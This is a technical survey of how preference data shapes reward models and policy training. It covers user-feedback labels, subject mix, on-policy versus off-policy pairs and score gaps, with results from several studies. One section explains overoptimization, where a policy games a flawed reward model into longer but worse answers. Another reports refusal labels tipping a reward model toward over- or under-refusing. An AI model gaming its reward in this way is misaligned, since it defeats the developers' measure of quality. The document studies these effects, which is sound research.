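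For the training data, the classifier sorted messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and defaulted to neutral when the evidence was weak. A relevant follow-up question counted as mildly positive. Peng and colleagues reclassified about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because the user had reacted positively within two turns on a similar topic. They discarded the remaining neutral cases, which left 186,000 responses at four levels.

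These responses have no rival to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry loss does not apply. The reward model instead estimates the probabilities that the user's satisfaction $y$ is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3, and its score is

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3).$$

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these scores are meant to be comparable across prompts. However, they can be affected by the difficulty of the prompt, which cancels out within a preference pair. If users complain more often about answers to programming requests, the reward model can learn to give such answers lower scores regardless of their quality.

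The feedback is also noisy, especially when a model correctly refuses a harmful request and the user objects. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for such unjustified complaints, and it corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. They then retrained their 4-billion-parameter reward model, leaving out this correction, the 12,000 reclassified cases, or both. The table shows the model's accuracy on the RM-Bench pairs with matched styles.

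| Training data | Chat | Harmful request, refusal is better | Harmless request, helpful answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 79.3% | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without reclassified neutral cases | 77.3% | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without corrected refusals | 80.0% | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without either | 77.0% | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Correcting so few labels may change the model's behaviour this much because refusals are rare in the logs, so a few hundred examples make up much of what the model learns about them. Without the correction, the reward model prefers an answer to a refusal almost regardless of the request. With it, accuracy rises by 62 points on harmful requests but falls by 25 on harmless ones. The check looked only for unfair complaints about refusals, so it could shift the labels only in favour of refusing.

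Peng and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter reward model matches or beats several larger ones, but the larger ones were built on older language models. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the same base model as Peng and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, which allows a fairer comparison of the data.

| Benchmark | Trained on 186,000 responses with user feedback | Trained on 26 million curated pairs |
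|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 93.7 |
| PPE, user votes | 62.5 | 70.6 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 73.4 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs only | 69.7 | 70.1 |

Training on the follow-up messages makes the model nearly as resistant to misleading style with about 1/140 as much data. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long answers that are wrong. The model trails by seven to eight points on the other three tests, even on user votes, where one might expect feedback from real users to help most.

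Peng and colleagues' reward model also helped train a policy. When it selected the pairs for DPO as training went on, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM selected them. They did not try reinforcement learning with the reward model.

In one of their experiments, they built datasets of equal size, some with ten times as many different users as others. The reward models trained on data from more users were consistently more accurate on RM-Bench. More users bring both more varied prompts and more varied standards of judgment, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Still, it suggests that a log dominated by a few heavy users is less useful than one of the same size from many users.

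Complaints can also serve as instructions. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) used the content of a complaint, such as a request for more detail, to generate a better response to the original prompt. The paper used this method to improve a language model and did not train a reward model, but the old and new responses could form a preference pair. Its subtitle calls user feedback "noisy as a learning signal".

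Applications can also record simpler signals, such as whether a user copies, likes or shares a response. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) explains why these are hard to use. Users copy a response only if they like it and bother to copy it, so they may also like responses they don't copy. Suppose users like 60% of responses and copy one in ten of those. They then copy 6% of all responses and like more than half of the other 94%, so labeling every uncopied response as bad would be wrong most of the time. If users also copy code more readily than advice, the reward model would learn to score code above advice. The paper therefore aims for a training loss that equals, on average, the loss that users' true preferences would have given.

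### The mix of subjects

Prompts also differ in subject, regardless of who writes them. The forty-dataset comparison includes several datasets devoted to code or mathematics, shown here alongside UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset.

| Training data | PPE, user votes | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general) | 64.4 | 68.2 | 71.8 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
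| AceCodePair-300K (code) | 56.6 | 57.2 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| CodeUltraFeedback (code) | 61.2 | 65.0 | 69.1 | 60.9 | 62.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs (code) | 58.1 | 57.7 | 64.9 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Math-Step-DPO-10K (mathematics) | 55.1 | 53.4 | 67.5 | 61.0 | 60.2 |

All the specialized datasets have lower averages than UltraFeedback, but they transfer surprisingly well. AceCodePair-300K, which consists of program comparisons, has the third-highest RM-Bench score of all forty datasets and nearly equals UltraFeedback on JudgeBench. It trails UltraFeedback by 8 points on user votes and by 11 on RMB, whose prompts come from real users. Comparing programs apparently teaches a reward model something general about spotting errors, but little about what people like in a letter or advice.

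Subject matter only partly explains the results, since CodeUltraFeedback shows nearly the opposite pattern, with a respectable RMB score and a weak JudgeBench score. The mathematics dataset has only about 10,000 pairs, so it may rank low partly because its reward model was barely trained.

General collections don't cover all categories of prompts evenly. Liu and colleagues used language models to sort the prompts in SynPref-40M into categories, and annotators agreed with 96% of the assignments in a sample.

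| Category | Share of SynPref-40M |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 40.4% |
| Coding and debugging | 32.7% |
| Advice seeking | 10.9% |
| Mathematics | 7.5% |
| Creative writing | 4.1% |
| Reasoning | 2.2% |
| Everything else, including planning, editing and role play | 2.1% |

Over 95% of the pairs are in English. These proportions largely reflect what was publicly available, and there is no particular reason to think they are ideal. But even a small share of such a huge dataset can be a lot of data. The 0.37% for role play would come to about 148,000 pairs, more than many whole datasets contain.

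Malik and colleagues offer some evidence that the mix matters, although the two datasets they compared differ in much more than their subjects. They trained reward models on Skywork's preference data, on the Tulu preference data and on both. The Skywork data was particularly helpful for safety and for recognizing on-topic answers, while the Tulu data was better for factuality. In mathematics, performance depended on the underlying language model, and the choice of data made no clear difference.

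Xu and colleagues came closer to changing the mix alone. Because Magpie data contains little reasoning, they added 150,000 generated examples of mathematics, code and reasoning to 300,000 general ones. With the added examples, the model trained by imitation scored 63.1 rather than 47.9 on GSM8K (school mathematics), but 50.8 rather than 52.5 on TruthfulQA (resistance to common misconceptions). The experiment also increased the amount of data and involved no reward model.

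None of these comparisons varies the share of one subject while keeping the responses, labeller and number of pairs the same. With Magpie, such an experiment would be fairly cheap. A researcher could steer one model to produce sets of prompts with different shares of code, from none to all, have one labeller judge every pair, and train a reward model on each set.

### PPO on unfamiliar prompts

A mismatch in prompts can also do harm after the reward model is trained. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on prompts from the Tulu preference data, but two of the reward models built on Tulu models had been trained only on Skywork data. Those two improved the policy by about 3 to 4 points, while the reward models trained on the Tulu prompts improved it by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

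Their RewardBench 2 scores did not predict this. A benchmark tests a reward model on the benchmark's own prompts, but during PPO the reward model scores the policy's responses to the developer's prompts thousands of times, and any errors in those scores can add up.

Malik and colleagues attribute the loss to the difference in prompts. This is plausible, but the Skywork and Tulu pairs also differ in their responses and labels, and there were only two runs. A cleaner test would run PPO on Skywork prompts with the same Skywork-trained reward models. If the policies then improved as much as the others, the prompts would be the likely cause.

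The successful reinforcement learning runs by Liu and colleagues are consistent with that explanation. They took their training prompts from the same pool as their preference data, so their reward models scored responses to the kinds of prompts they had been trained on. This may partly explain why the runs succeeded even though the reward model and the policy came from different model families. A developer who already knows which prompts PPO will use can create the same match by collecting preference pairs on those prompts.

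## Responses from the model being trained or from other models

A reward model can have to score unfamiliar responses even when the prompt is familiar. Most responses in public preference datasets come from models other than the one a developer wants to train, and pairs sampled from that model (on-policy pairs) go out of date as training changes it. The usual advice is still to collect on-policy pairs. The theory behind this advice is sound but applies to fewer cases than it appears to. The few experiments that vary the source of a reward model's training data favour a large share of on-policy pairs, but they don't show that all pairs should be on-policy.

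### An example with response length

Suppose that the quality of an answer depends only on its length $L$ in tokens and peaks at 300:

$$q(L) = -\left(\frac{L-300}{100}\right)^2.$$

All the training responses have between 100 and 300 tokens, and the reward model can only learn a score proportional to length, $r(L) = wL$. In this range the longer answer is always better, so training makes $w$ positive and the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Between 300 and 500 tokens the shorter answer is always better, so the same reward model gets every pair wrong.

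Suppose a developer uses this reward model to train a policy whose answers are initially 100 to 300 tokens long. Training makes the answers longer, and they improve until they reach 300 tokens. The score keeps rising past that length, so the answers keep growing. At 500 tokens, the score is higher still, but the answers are only as good as a 100-token answer. Researchers call this *overoptimization*.

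More pairs from the same range would not help. Pairs of 300 to 500 tokens would make $w$ negative, which would correct the ranking in that range but make it wrong below 300. Pairs spread evenly from 100 to 500 tokens would be even worse, because the longer answer would be preferred half the time and $w$ would end up near zero, making the reward model useless at every length.

A reward model that could learn a curve, $r(L) = aL + bL^2$, would avoid this dilemma, and might not even need the longer answers to do so. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model with $q$ as the score, a 200-token answer beats a 100-token one 95% of the time, but a 300-token answer beats a 200-token one only 73% of the time. With enough pairs, the model could locate the peak from this shrinking advantage. This works only because the assumed curve has the right shape. A neural network can fit the training range equally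 well with many curves that differ outside it.

Pairs from the policy are therefore useful for two separate reasons. A reward model of limited form should fit the responses it will score, even if it then fits others less well. A flexible model doesn't face that trade-off, but it still needs information about the responses it will score. Adding off-policy pairs can therefore harm a limited model but may help a flexible one.

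### Why the fitted scores depend on the sampling model

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, make the general point by writing down what Bradley-Terry training finds with unlimited data:

$$r^{\pi} = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y,y' \sim \pi}\left[\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model that wrote both responses, $y_w$ is the response a randomly chosen person preferred, and $y_l$ is the other response. The formula gives more weight to comparisons that occur more often under $\pi$, so the fitted scores can depend on $\pi$.

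An example they use for another purpose shows an extreme case of this. It has three responses, A, B and C, and three equal-sized groups of people. One group always prefers B to A, another A to C, and the third C to B. Each group is indifferent between the responses in the other two pairs and chooses at random. Across the whole population, B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each two times in three.

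No set of three scores can express this cycle, so the fitted scores depend on how often the sampling model writes each response. If it mostly writes A and B, in equal amounts, and only rarely C, then B scores $\ln 2 = 0.69$ above A, with C halfway between them. If it mostly writes B and C, and only rarely A, then C scores 0.69 above B, with A halfway between them. B goes from the highest score to the lowest even though the preferences are the same in both cases.

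Munos and colleagues propose training a *preference model* instead, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers one to the other. That probability doesn't depend on how often the responses appear in the data. They acknowledge, however, that a preference model trained on finite data will still be more accurate on the kinds of pairs that are most common in its training data.

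The argument does not show that the sampling model always matters. If people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the reward model can represent them, unlimited data gives the same differences between scores for any sampling model that writes every response at least occasionally. How much the source matters therefore depends on how badly those assumptions fail, and the argument alone doesn't answer that. (Psychologists have long disagreed about whether individuals have cyclic preferences, but as the example shows, a group can have them even if none of its members do.)

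### Reweighting old pairs

PPO creates its own version of the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a developer who does everything by the book and samples all the pairs from the policy's starting checkpoint, $\pi^1$. With unlimited data, training finds the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that fit best on pairs from $\pi^1$. After some PPO updates the policy is $\pi^i$, and the developer would now prefer the parameters $\theta^*$ that fit best on pairs from $\pi^i$. By the definition of $\theta^*$,

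$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*),$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}$ is the average loss on pairs from the current policy. The two sides are generally equal only at the start of training. In statistical terms the estimate is *inconsistent*, meaning that even unlimited data from $\pi^1$ does not bring it to the right answer for $\pi^i$. The proof assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, as the straight line could not in the length example.

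Their remedy needs no new responses or labels. It multiplies each old pair's loss by an *importance weight*, which measures how much more likely the current policy is to write that pair:

$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

If the preferred response has become four times as likely and the rejected response half as likely, the pair gets a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2. With these weights, the average loss on the old pairs equals the average loss on pairs from the current policy, and the estimate is consistent again. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a tiny neural network, three rounds of reweighting and retraining brought the policy close to the best possible result, while ordinary PPO stalled.

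For language models, they retrained the reward model after every 100,000 samples of PPO training. They used a larger reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, in place of human labellers and to measure how often the policy's response beat a reference response. On a summarization task, Pythia 1B won 73.6% of these comparisons with two retrainings, against 62.9% with ordinary PPO (averages over three runs). In single runs with three other models, retraining raised the summarization win rate by between 9 and 28 percentage points. In two runs on a chatbot task, it raised the win rate by only about 3 points.

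The weights may not explain much of this improvement. Raw importance weights are unusable for text because they are multiplied across tokens. If each token in two 50-token responses has become 10% more likely, the pair's weight is about 14,000, and a handful of such pairs would dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 14,000 into 1.01, and reduced their spread further with a second adjustment. As a result, the retrained reward model learned from almost equally weighted pairs.

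The PPO penalty normally keeps the policy close to its starting checkpoint, but at each retraining they also changed it to keep the policy close to the latest version. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the changed penalty won 67.5%, and the full method with one retraining won 68.6%. A second retraining raised the full method to 71.7%. Most of the initial gain therefore came from letting the policy move further in stages. The language model experiments are weak evidence that the reweighted reward model was more accurate.

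The method also requires the probability of each response under the model that wrote it. A developer has these probabilities for responses from an earlier version of the policy, but not for responses written by people or by most commercial models.

Collecting new responses without reliable labels does not always improve results. Ackermann and colleagues tested their own implementation of a rival method that samples new responses from the current policy, labels them automatically and retrains the reward model on them. Their implementation did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons.

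### Reward models with different shares of on-policy pairs

The most informative experiment is in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which varied the share of on-policy pairs while keeping the prompts, the labeller and the number of pairs the same.

Their policy was Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on example answers. They built five training sets from about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with two responses sampled from the policy for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts. The remaining prompts kept their original UltraFeedback responses, which other models had written. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs and served as the standard of quality throughout. The researchers trained a reward model on each set, starting from the policy, which avoided the base-model mismatch that undermined some of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

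They measured accuracy on 500 prompts from the part of UltraFeedback reserved for training the policy. For on-policy accuracy, they sampled ten responses to each prompt from the policy and checked how often the reward model ranked pairs of them in the same order as ArmoRM. For off-policy accuracy, they did the same with the original UltraFeedback responses to those prompts.

| On-policy share of training pairs | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Reward variance |
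|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

As the share of on-policy pairs fell, accuracy on the policy's responses fell steadily and accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses mostly rose, as the theory predicts. Replacing a quarter of the on-policy pairs with UltraFeedback pairs lowered on-policy accuracy by only 0.4 points and raised off-policy accuracy by 10 points. Including about 8,000 on-policy pairs closed about two fifths of the gap in on-policy accuracy between the purely off-policy and purely on-policy reward models.

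The team repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B, with Pythia-1B fine-tuned on UltraFeedback responses, and with another reward model instead of ArmoRM. Across all four versions, replacing a quarter of the on-policy pairs lowered scores on the policy's responses by at most 1.5 points and raised them on UltraFeedback's by 7 to 16 points. Replacing all the on-policy pairs lowered scores on the policy's responses by 7 to 14 points. These reward models were evidently flexible enough to learn about both kinds of response, so the straight-line example overstates the danger of mixing. Part of the small drop may come from having fewer on-policy pairs, since the total number of pairs stayed fixed.

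Purely on-policy data transferred worst to responses from other sources. In the first Pythia-1B version, the reward model trained only on the policy's responses ranked 54.6% of UltraFeedback's pairs correctly, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

Razin and colleagues then used each reward model to train the policy for six epochs with RLOO, a simpler method related to PPO, and tracked both the reward model's own score and ArmoRM's. Reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy produced smaller gains in ArmoRM's score and tended to cause overoptimization, even though an evaluation only on UltraFeedback pairs would have ranked them near the top.

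Results from four ready-made reward models also suggest that similar accuracy on a preference dataset does not guarantee similar accuracy on a policy's responses. GRM-Gemma-2-2B and RM-Gemma-2B ranked UltraFeedback pairs with accuracies of 80.2% and 80.0%, but GRM-Gemma-2-2B was 4 to 8 points more accurate on responses from six policies. When the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with RM-Gemma-2B, that reward model's own score rose by 0.583 and ArmoRM's rose by 0.094. Training with GRM-Gemma-2-2B raised its own score by less (0.331) but ArmoRM's by more (0.140). GRM-Gemma-2-2B gave better results for all six policies, although the differences for the four Llama policies were too small to mean much.

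The reward model's accuracy does not fully explain the results of these runs. Policy gradient methods such as PPO and RLOO make a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, training changes the policy only slowly, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly. Razin and colleagues measure this with the *reward variance*, the spread of scores across the policy's responses to the same prompt, after putting all reward models on a common scale. They also built an artificial reward model that ranked every pair exactly as ArmoRM did but shrank the score differences on half the prompts. Despite its perfect accuracy, it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did.

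On-policy training pairs raised the variance from 0.314 to 0.630, presumably because training had pushed apart the scores of similar responses. The purely on-policy reward model therefore had both higher variance and higher on-policy accuracy, and the training runs do not fully separate the effects of the two. The runs with a policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback responses come closest. The variance hardly depended on the training set in those runs, but on-policy accuracy still fell from 70.2% with only on-policy pairs to 56.7% with none. The variance doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which uses only the ranking of the responses.

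The language models were small and old, and a reward model supplied the "true" preferences. The researchers measured accuracy only on the policy's starting responses, not on those it generated later in training. Still, they changed one thing at a time, which few studies of preference data do.

### Changing the response writer with newer models

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested a more extreme contrast. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, which had no training as an assistant, and the off-policy responses came from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each prompt, the paper sampled two responses from one of these models and had GPT-4.1 label the pair. It trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these pairs, then used the reward models to train the policy with GRPO, another relative of PPO.

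| Who wrote the training pairs | Policy's win rate | Policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both kinds of pair | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Gemini's responses were better written but made worse training data, probably because both responses in a Gemini pair are good, so the label depends on fine distinctions. The training data would then contain few of the cruder mistakes that an untrained policy makes, which the reward model will have to penalize.

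Adding the off-policy Gemini pairs gave the highest win rate but brought no gain or visible harm on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. *Chasing the Tail* concludes that these pairs taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to an AI judge. This is plausible, since GPT-4.1 both labelled the pairs and decided the win rates, but the mixed set may also have contained twice as many pairs.

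In a mathematics experiment, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, similarly varied the source of the solutions. Unlike the other reward models here, theirs is a language model, Qwen3-32B, that reasons in writing about a solution before scoring it, and they trained it on solutions labelled correct or incorrect instead of on preference pairs. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 35.2 on five sets of competition problems before reinforcement learning.

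| Reward model | Policy's average on five tests | Average without HMMT24 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's solutions | 43.4 | 45.9 |
| Trained on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's solutions | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| Trained on Qwen3-8B's solutions | 40.4 | 44.6 |
| No special training | 41.9 | 45.7 |

Training improved all three reward models on held-out solutions of the kind they had trained on, but only the one trained on the policy's own solutions produced a better policy than the untrained reward model did. Solutions from a weaker model and from a stronger one did not help, so the ability of the model that wrote the solutions does not explain the result. Qwen3-8B's solutions did not help even though it belongs to the same model family as the policy.

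The on-policy reward model scores highest, and Aggarwal and colleagues present this as clear support for on-policy training. But much of the lead comes from one test, the HMMT24 competition problems. Without that test, the on-policy model's lead over the off-policy ones shrinks from between 2 and 3 points to 1.3, and its lead over the untrained one almost disappears. In mathematics, on-policy data may therefore mainly avoid making a strong reward model worse rather than improve it.

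### What off-policy pairs are good for

On-policy pairs have to be collected for every new policy, and ideally again as the policy changes. Pan and colleagues point out that methods that keep sampling new pairs during training need a person or a reward model to judge them, which adds to the cost. Existing off-policy pairs can be used at no extra cost. A common compromise is to generate one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mix it with existing datasets, similar to the mixed training sets in the Pythia experiment.

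Off-policy pairs can also cover responses that the policy doesn't write yet. In the length example, a policy that writes 100 to 300 tokens will never produce a pair that shows the harm in a 400-token answer. A model that rambles will. Provided the reward model is flexible enough to learn both halves of the curve, such pairs warn it about a mistake before the policy begins to make it. The same holds for good answers, if a weak policy rarely produces any. (The benefit is smaller if the strong model's response always wins, because the reward model may then learn to recognize the writer.)

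Off-policy pairs can be enough to train a useful reward model for open-ended conversation. Liu and colleagues improved two different policies on chat tests using a reward model from the second Skywork series, which was trained on public pairs written mostly by other models. In an independent check, Aggarwal and colleagues used the same reward model as a baseline for training Qwen3-1.7B. The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.5% to 43.0% when it reasoned before answering and from 27.8% to 34.9% when it didn't. On competition mathematics, training with this reward model raised the average only from 35.2 to 36.0, or to 37.3 when the training problems were easier to check.

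This contrast fits the idea that judging mathematics requires familiarity with the policy's particular errors, while what makes a chat response pleasant varies less between writers. It doesn't prove that idea, because the chat and mathematics runs used different prompts and tests, and a reward model that outputs a score without reasoning may be poor at checking mathematics regardless of who wrote its training pairs. The study included no on-policy reward model for chat, so it is unclear how much better one would have done.

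DPO studies have mixed results and are only indirect evidence about reward models. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of transfer between languages, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on pairs it had written itself. With pairs written by aya-3B, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes the gap to the source of the responses rather than their quality, because the gap appears whichever other model wrote the pairs. But aya-3B is much smaller than EuroLLM-9B, so weaker responses could also explain part of this result.

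Another DPO experiment isolates the effect of outdated pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) trained Pythia-1.4B on summarization, either with new pairs from the current policy each round or by reusing the first round's pairs. The new pairs led to clearly better summaries. The paper calls the reused pairs off-policy, although the same model wrote them at the start of its training. Pairs that a developer samples only once, from the starting checkpoint, become off-policy in the same way as the model trains.

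The evidence on the other side comes from *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice?* (2025), which trained several models with two rounds of DPO, using every combination of on-policy and off-policy pairs. Off-policy pairs improved Zephyr by 3.0 to 12.7 points, depending on the stage of training, while on-policy pairs made Phi-2, a small model, slightly worse. In other runs, on-policy pairs worked better in the second round if the first had used off-policy pairs. A weak model's own responses may contain too few good answers to learn from. If so, it makes sense to start with other models' responses and switch to the policy's own once they have improved.

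## How many models write the responses and how far apart the two are

Dataset builders can get more varied responses by adding models or by changing sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. This variety across the dataset does not determine the gap in quality within each pair. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, collected responses from 17 open models and had a language model score them from 0 to 9. Thirteen of the models averaged between 6.4 and 7.1, and the most common gaps between two responses to the same prompt were 0 and 1. A single model can produce a much wider gap if it solves a mathematics problem on one attempt and fails on the next.

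### What easy pairs and near-ties teach

An easy pair soon has little effect on the reward model's training, because the gradient shrinks as the chosen response's score pulls ahead of the rejected one's. At a lead of 5, the gradient separating the two scores is about 75 times smaller than at a tie. If every pair sets a fluent answer against gibberish, the loss falls almost to zero and little training signal remains for learning subtler differences.

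Labels are unreliable when two responses are nearly tied. If the true scores differ by 0.2, labellers who follow the Bradley-Terry model pick the better response only 55% of the time. Sun and colleagues calculate how often labels are right across a whole dataset. They assume that the quality of responses to a prompt follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and that a labeller comparing two responses whose quality differs by $\Delta$ is right with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where a larger $\beta$ means a more careful labeller. With $\beta s = 1$, a pair of random responses gets the right label 67.5% of the time. Doubling either $s$ or $\beta$ raises this to 77.8%.

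It might seem to follow that wider gaps are always better, but Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive a more complicated answer. If the reward model can represent the true scores, the amount that a pair contributes to the precision of the fitted parameters is proportional to

$$\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)\; g\,g^{\top},$$

where $d$ is the true gap and $g$ is the difference between the gradients of the two scores, a measure of how differently the scores depend on the model's parameters. The first part is largest for a tie and shrinks as the gap grows. The second part is large when the responses differ a lot. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best pairs contain responses of similar quality that are otherwise very different.

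The two requirements often conflict. Suppose two responses differ in only one feature, the true score equals the amount of that feature, and the gap is $d$. The pair then contributes $d^2\sigma(d)\sigma(-d)$, which is 0.06 at a gap of 0.5, 0.44 at 2.4 and 0.09 at 6. In this simple case, the contribution peaks at a moderate gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

Comparing two responses of nearly equal quality can still be informative if they differ in several ways. One explanation may be thorough but dull, and another brief but lively. A single label for such a pair is nearly random, but many such labels show how much dullness people will accept for thoroughness. This works only if the labellers' errors are random. If they decide close comparisons by picking the longer answer, the reward model learns to score length.

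### What AIR tested

He and colleagues varied one part of a preference dataset at a time. They started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same policy Malik and colleagues used. For each prompt, a judge scored eight responses, four sampled from Tulu at a high temperature and four from other models. Each experiment trained the policy with DPO on 30,000 pairs, and the results are averages over up to six benchmarks. No experiment trained a reward model, so the evidence about reward models is indirect.

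| What varied | Best setting | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Type of judge | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with a scoring prompt | 1.4 over a leading reward model |
| Judging prompt | One response at a time, without guidelines | 1.7 to 3.1 over showing the judge both responses |
| Scoring method | One deterministic score | 1.9 over the average of five random runs, 1.4 over a probability-weighted score |
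| Choice of prompts | Prompts on which different models score alike | 2.2 over prompts that two language models rated highly |
| Score gap within pairs | 2 or 3 | 1.29 over a gap of 1, 5.42 over gaps of 4 or more |
| Score of the chosen response | 8 or 9 | 9.35 over 6 or lower |
| Source of the responses | One on-policy response paired with each off-policy one | 1.38 over purely off-policy, 2.56 over purely on-policy |

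They also compared single questions with longer conversations, which helped only with the second turn of one chat benchmark.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, the reward model that did worse than Llama as a judge, scores ten points higher than Llama on RewardBench but favours style over correctness on RM-Bench. Its labels may have passed that bias on to models trained on them. This would harm a reward model at least as much as a DPO policy, since a reward model learns only from the labels.

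The result for scoring methods is surprising because averaging several scores normally reduces noise. He et al. credit the consistency of deterministic scoring. Near-ties may also explain it. Two responses often get the same whole-number score, so they can't form a preference pair. Averaging turns many of these ties into tiny gaps, which produce pairs with doubtful labels.

The results for score gaps fit the theory, since pairs with a gap of 1 probably include many wrong labels and pairs with a gap of 4 or more are too easy. The general pattern should carry over from DPO to reward models because they share the loss that makes easy pairs uninformative, but the best gap of 2 or 3 applies only to this judge's scale. The experiment also changed the quality of the rejected responses, because on a scale that ends at 9, the rejected response in a pair with a gap of 4 or more scored at most 5.

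The same effect may partly explain the finding about prompts. He and colleagues scored five responses to each prompt and preferred prompts where the variance of the scores was at most 1.5. With a variance that low, no two of the five scores can be 4 or more points apart, so this filter removes the widely spaced pairs that did worst in the other experiment.

Pairs with a high-scoring chosen response show the largest lead in the table, but this lead is the least likely to carry over because it may come from imitation. A reward model also has to rank mediocre responses, and a dataset of excellent answers contains few of them.

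### Mixing on-policy and off-policy responses within pairs

For the last comparison in the table, He and colleagues built four kinds of dataset from the same pool, each with four pairs per prompt and the same distribution of score gaps. The purely on-policy and purely off-policy datasets drew their pairs from the six possible among each prompt's four responses of that kind. The "low mix" drew from the ten possible pairs among one on-policy and four off-policy responses. The "mid mix", which performed best, paired one on-policy response with each of the four off-policy ones.

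In the mid mix, every label compares a response from the policy with one from another source, whereas in the mixed datasets of the Pythia experiment by Razin and colleagues, both responses in a pair came from the same source. The mid mix also draws on more sources than the purely on-policy dataset, so its lead of 2.56 points may come partly from variety as well as from the contrast with the policy.

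The mid mix works only if the preferred response can come from either side. He et al. tested two versions in which it always came from one side, and averaged the scores on three benchmarks. The untrained policy's average is 16.9.

| Pairs | Average |
|---|---|
| Mid mix, either response can win | 29.4 |
| On-policy response always chosen | 23.4 |
| Off-policy response always chosen | 15.9 |

When the off-policy response always won, DPO kept lowering the probability of the policy's own responses, and the policy ended up worse than before training. That mechanism is specific to DPO. He and colleagues also suspect that the models learned superficial signs of a response's source, a problem that applies fully to reward models.

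Finally, He and colleagues added the best settings one by one to an ordinary dataset of 14,000 pairs, which raised the average from 40.4 to 45.7. Scoring responses individually added 1.78 points, moderate gaps 0.45, higher-scoring responses 1.36, the mid mix 0.65 and low-variance prompts 1.07. Moderate gaps probably added so little because few gaps were wide to begin with. The main patterns held with a different judge, but they report no repeated runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

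### Choosing two responses from a larger pool

Sun and colleagues tested directly how the gap between paired responses affects explicit reward models. They sampled ten responses per prompt, scored them with an existing reward model in place of human labellers, and paired either the highest with the lowest or the two in the middle. They then trained reward models on each kind of pair and used them to pick the best of 500 responses. Models trained on the middle pairs often failed to improve the selected responses, while those trained on the highest-lowest pairs worked well. Random pairs had average score gaps about as small as those of the middle pairs, so ordinary sampling from one model may produce many near-ties.

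Finding the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten responses requires judging all ten. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) try to get wide gaps between the two responses with fewer judgments. For each prompt, 30 models from 12 families each write a response. A reward model predicts each response's score and how uncertain that prediction is, a selection rule picks two responses, and a language model judges only those two. The reward model then trains on the new labels before the next batch. The paper compares nine selection rules.

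| Rule | Responses it pairs | Responses to judge per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and one of the other three | 4 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of the pool | 30 |
| DeltaQwen | Qwen3 32B's (always chosen) and Qwen3 0.6B's (always rejected) | 0 |
| InfoMax | The two whose comparison is most uncertain | 2 |
| DTS and MaxMinLCB | Two that may both be among the best | 2 |
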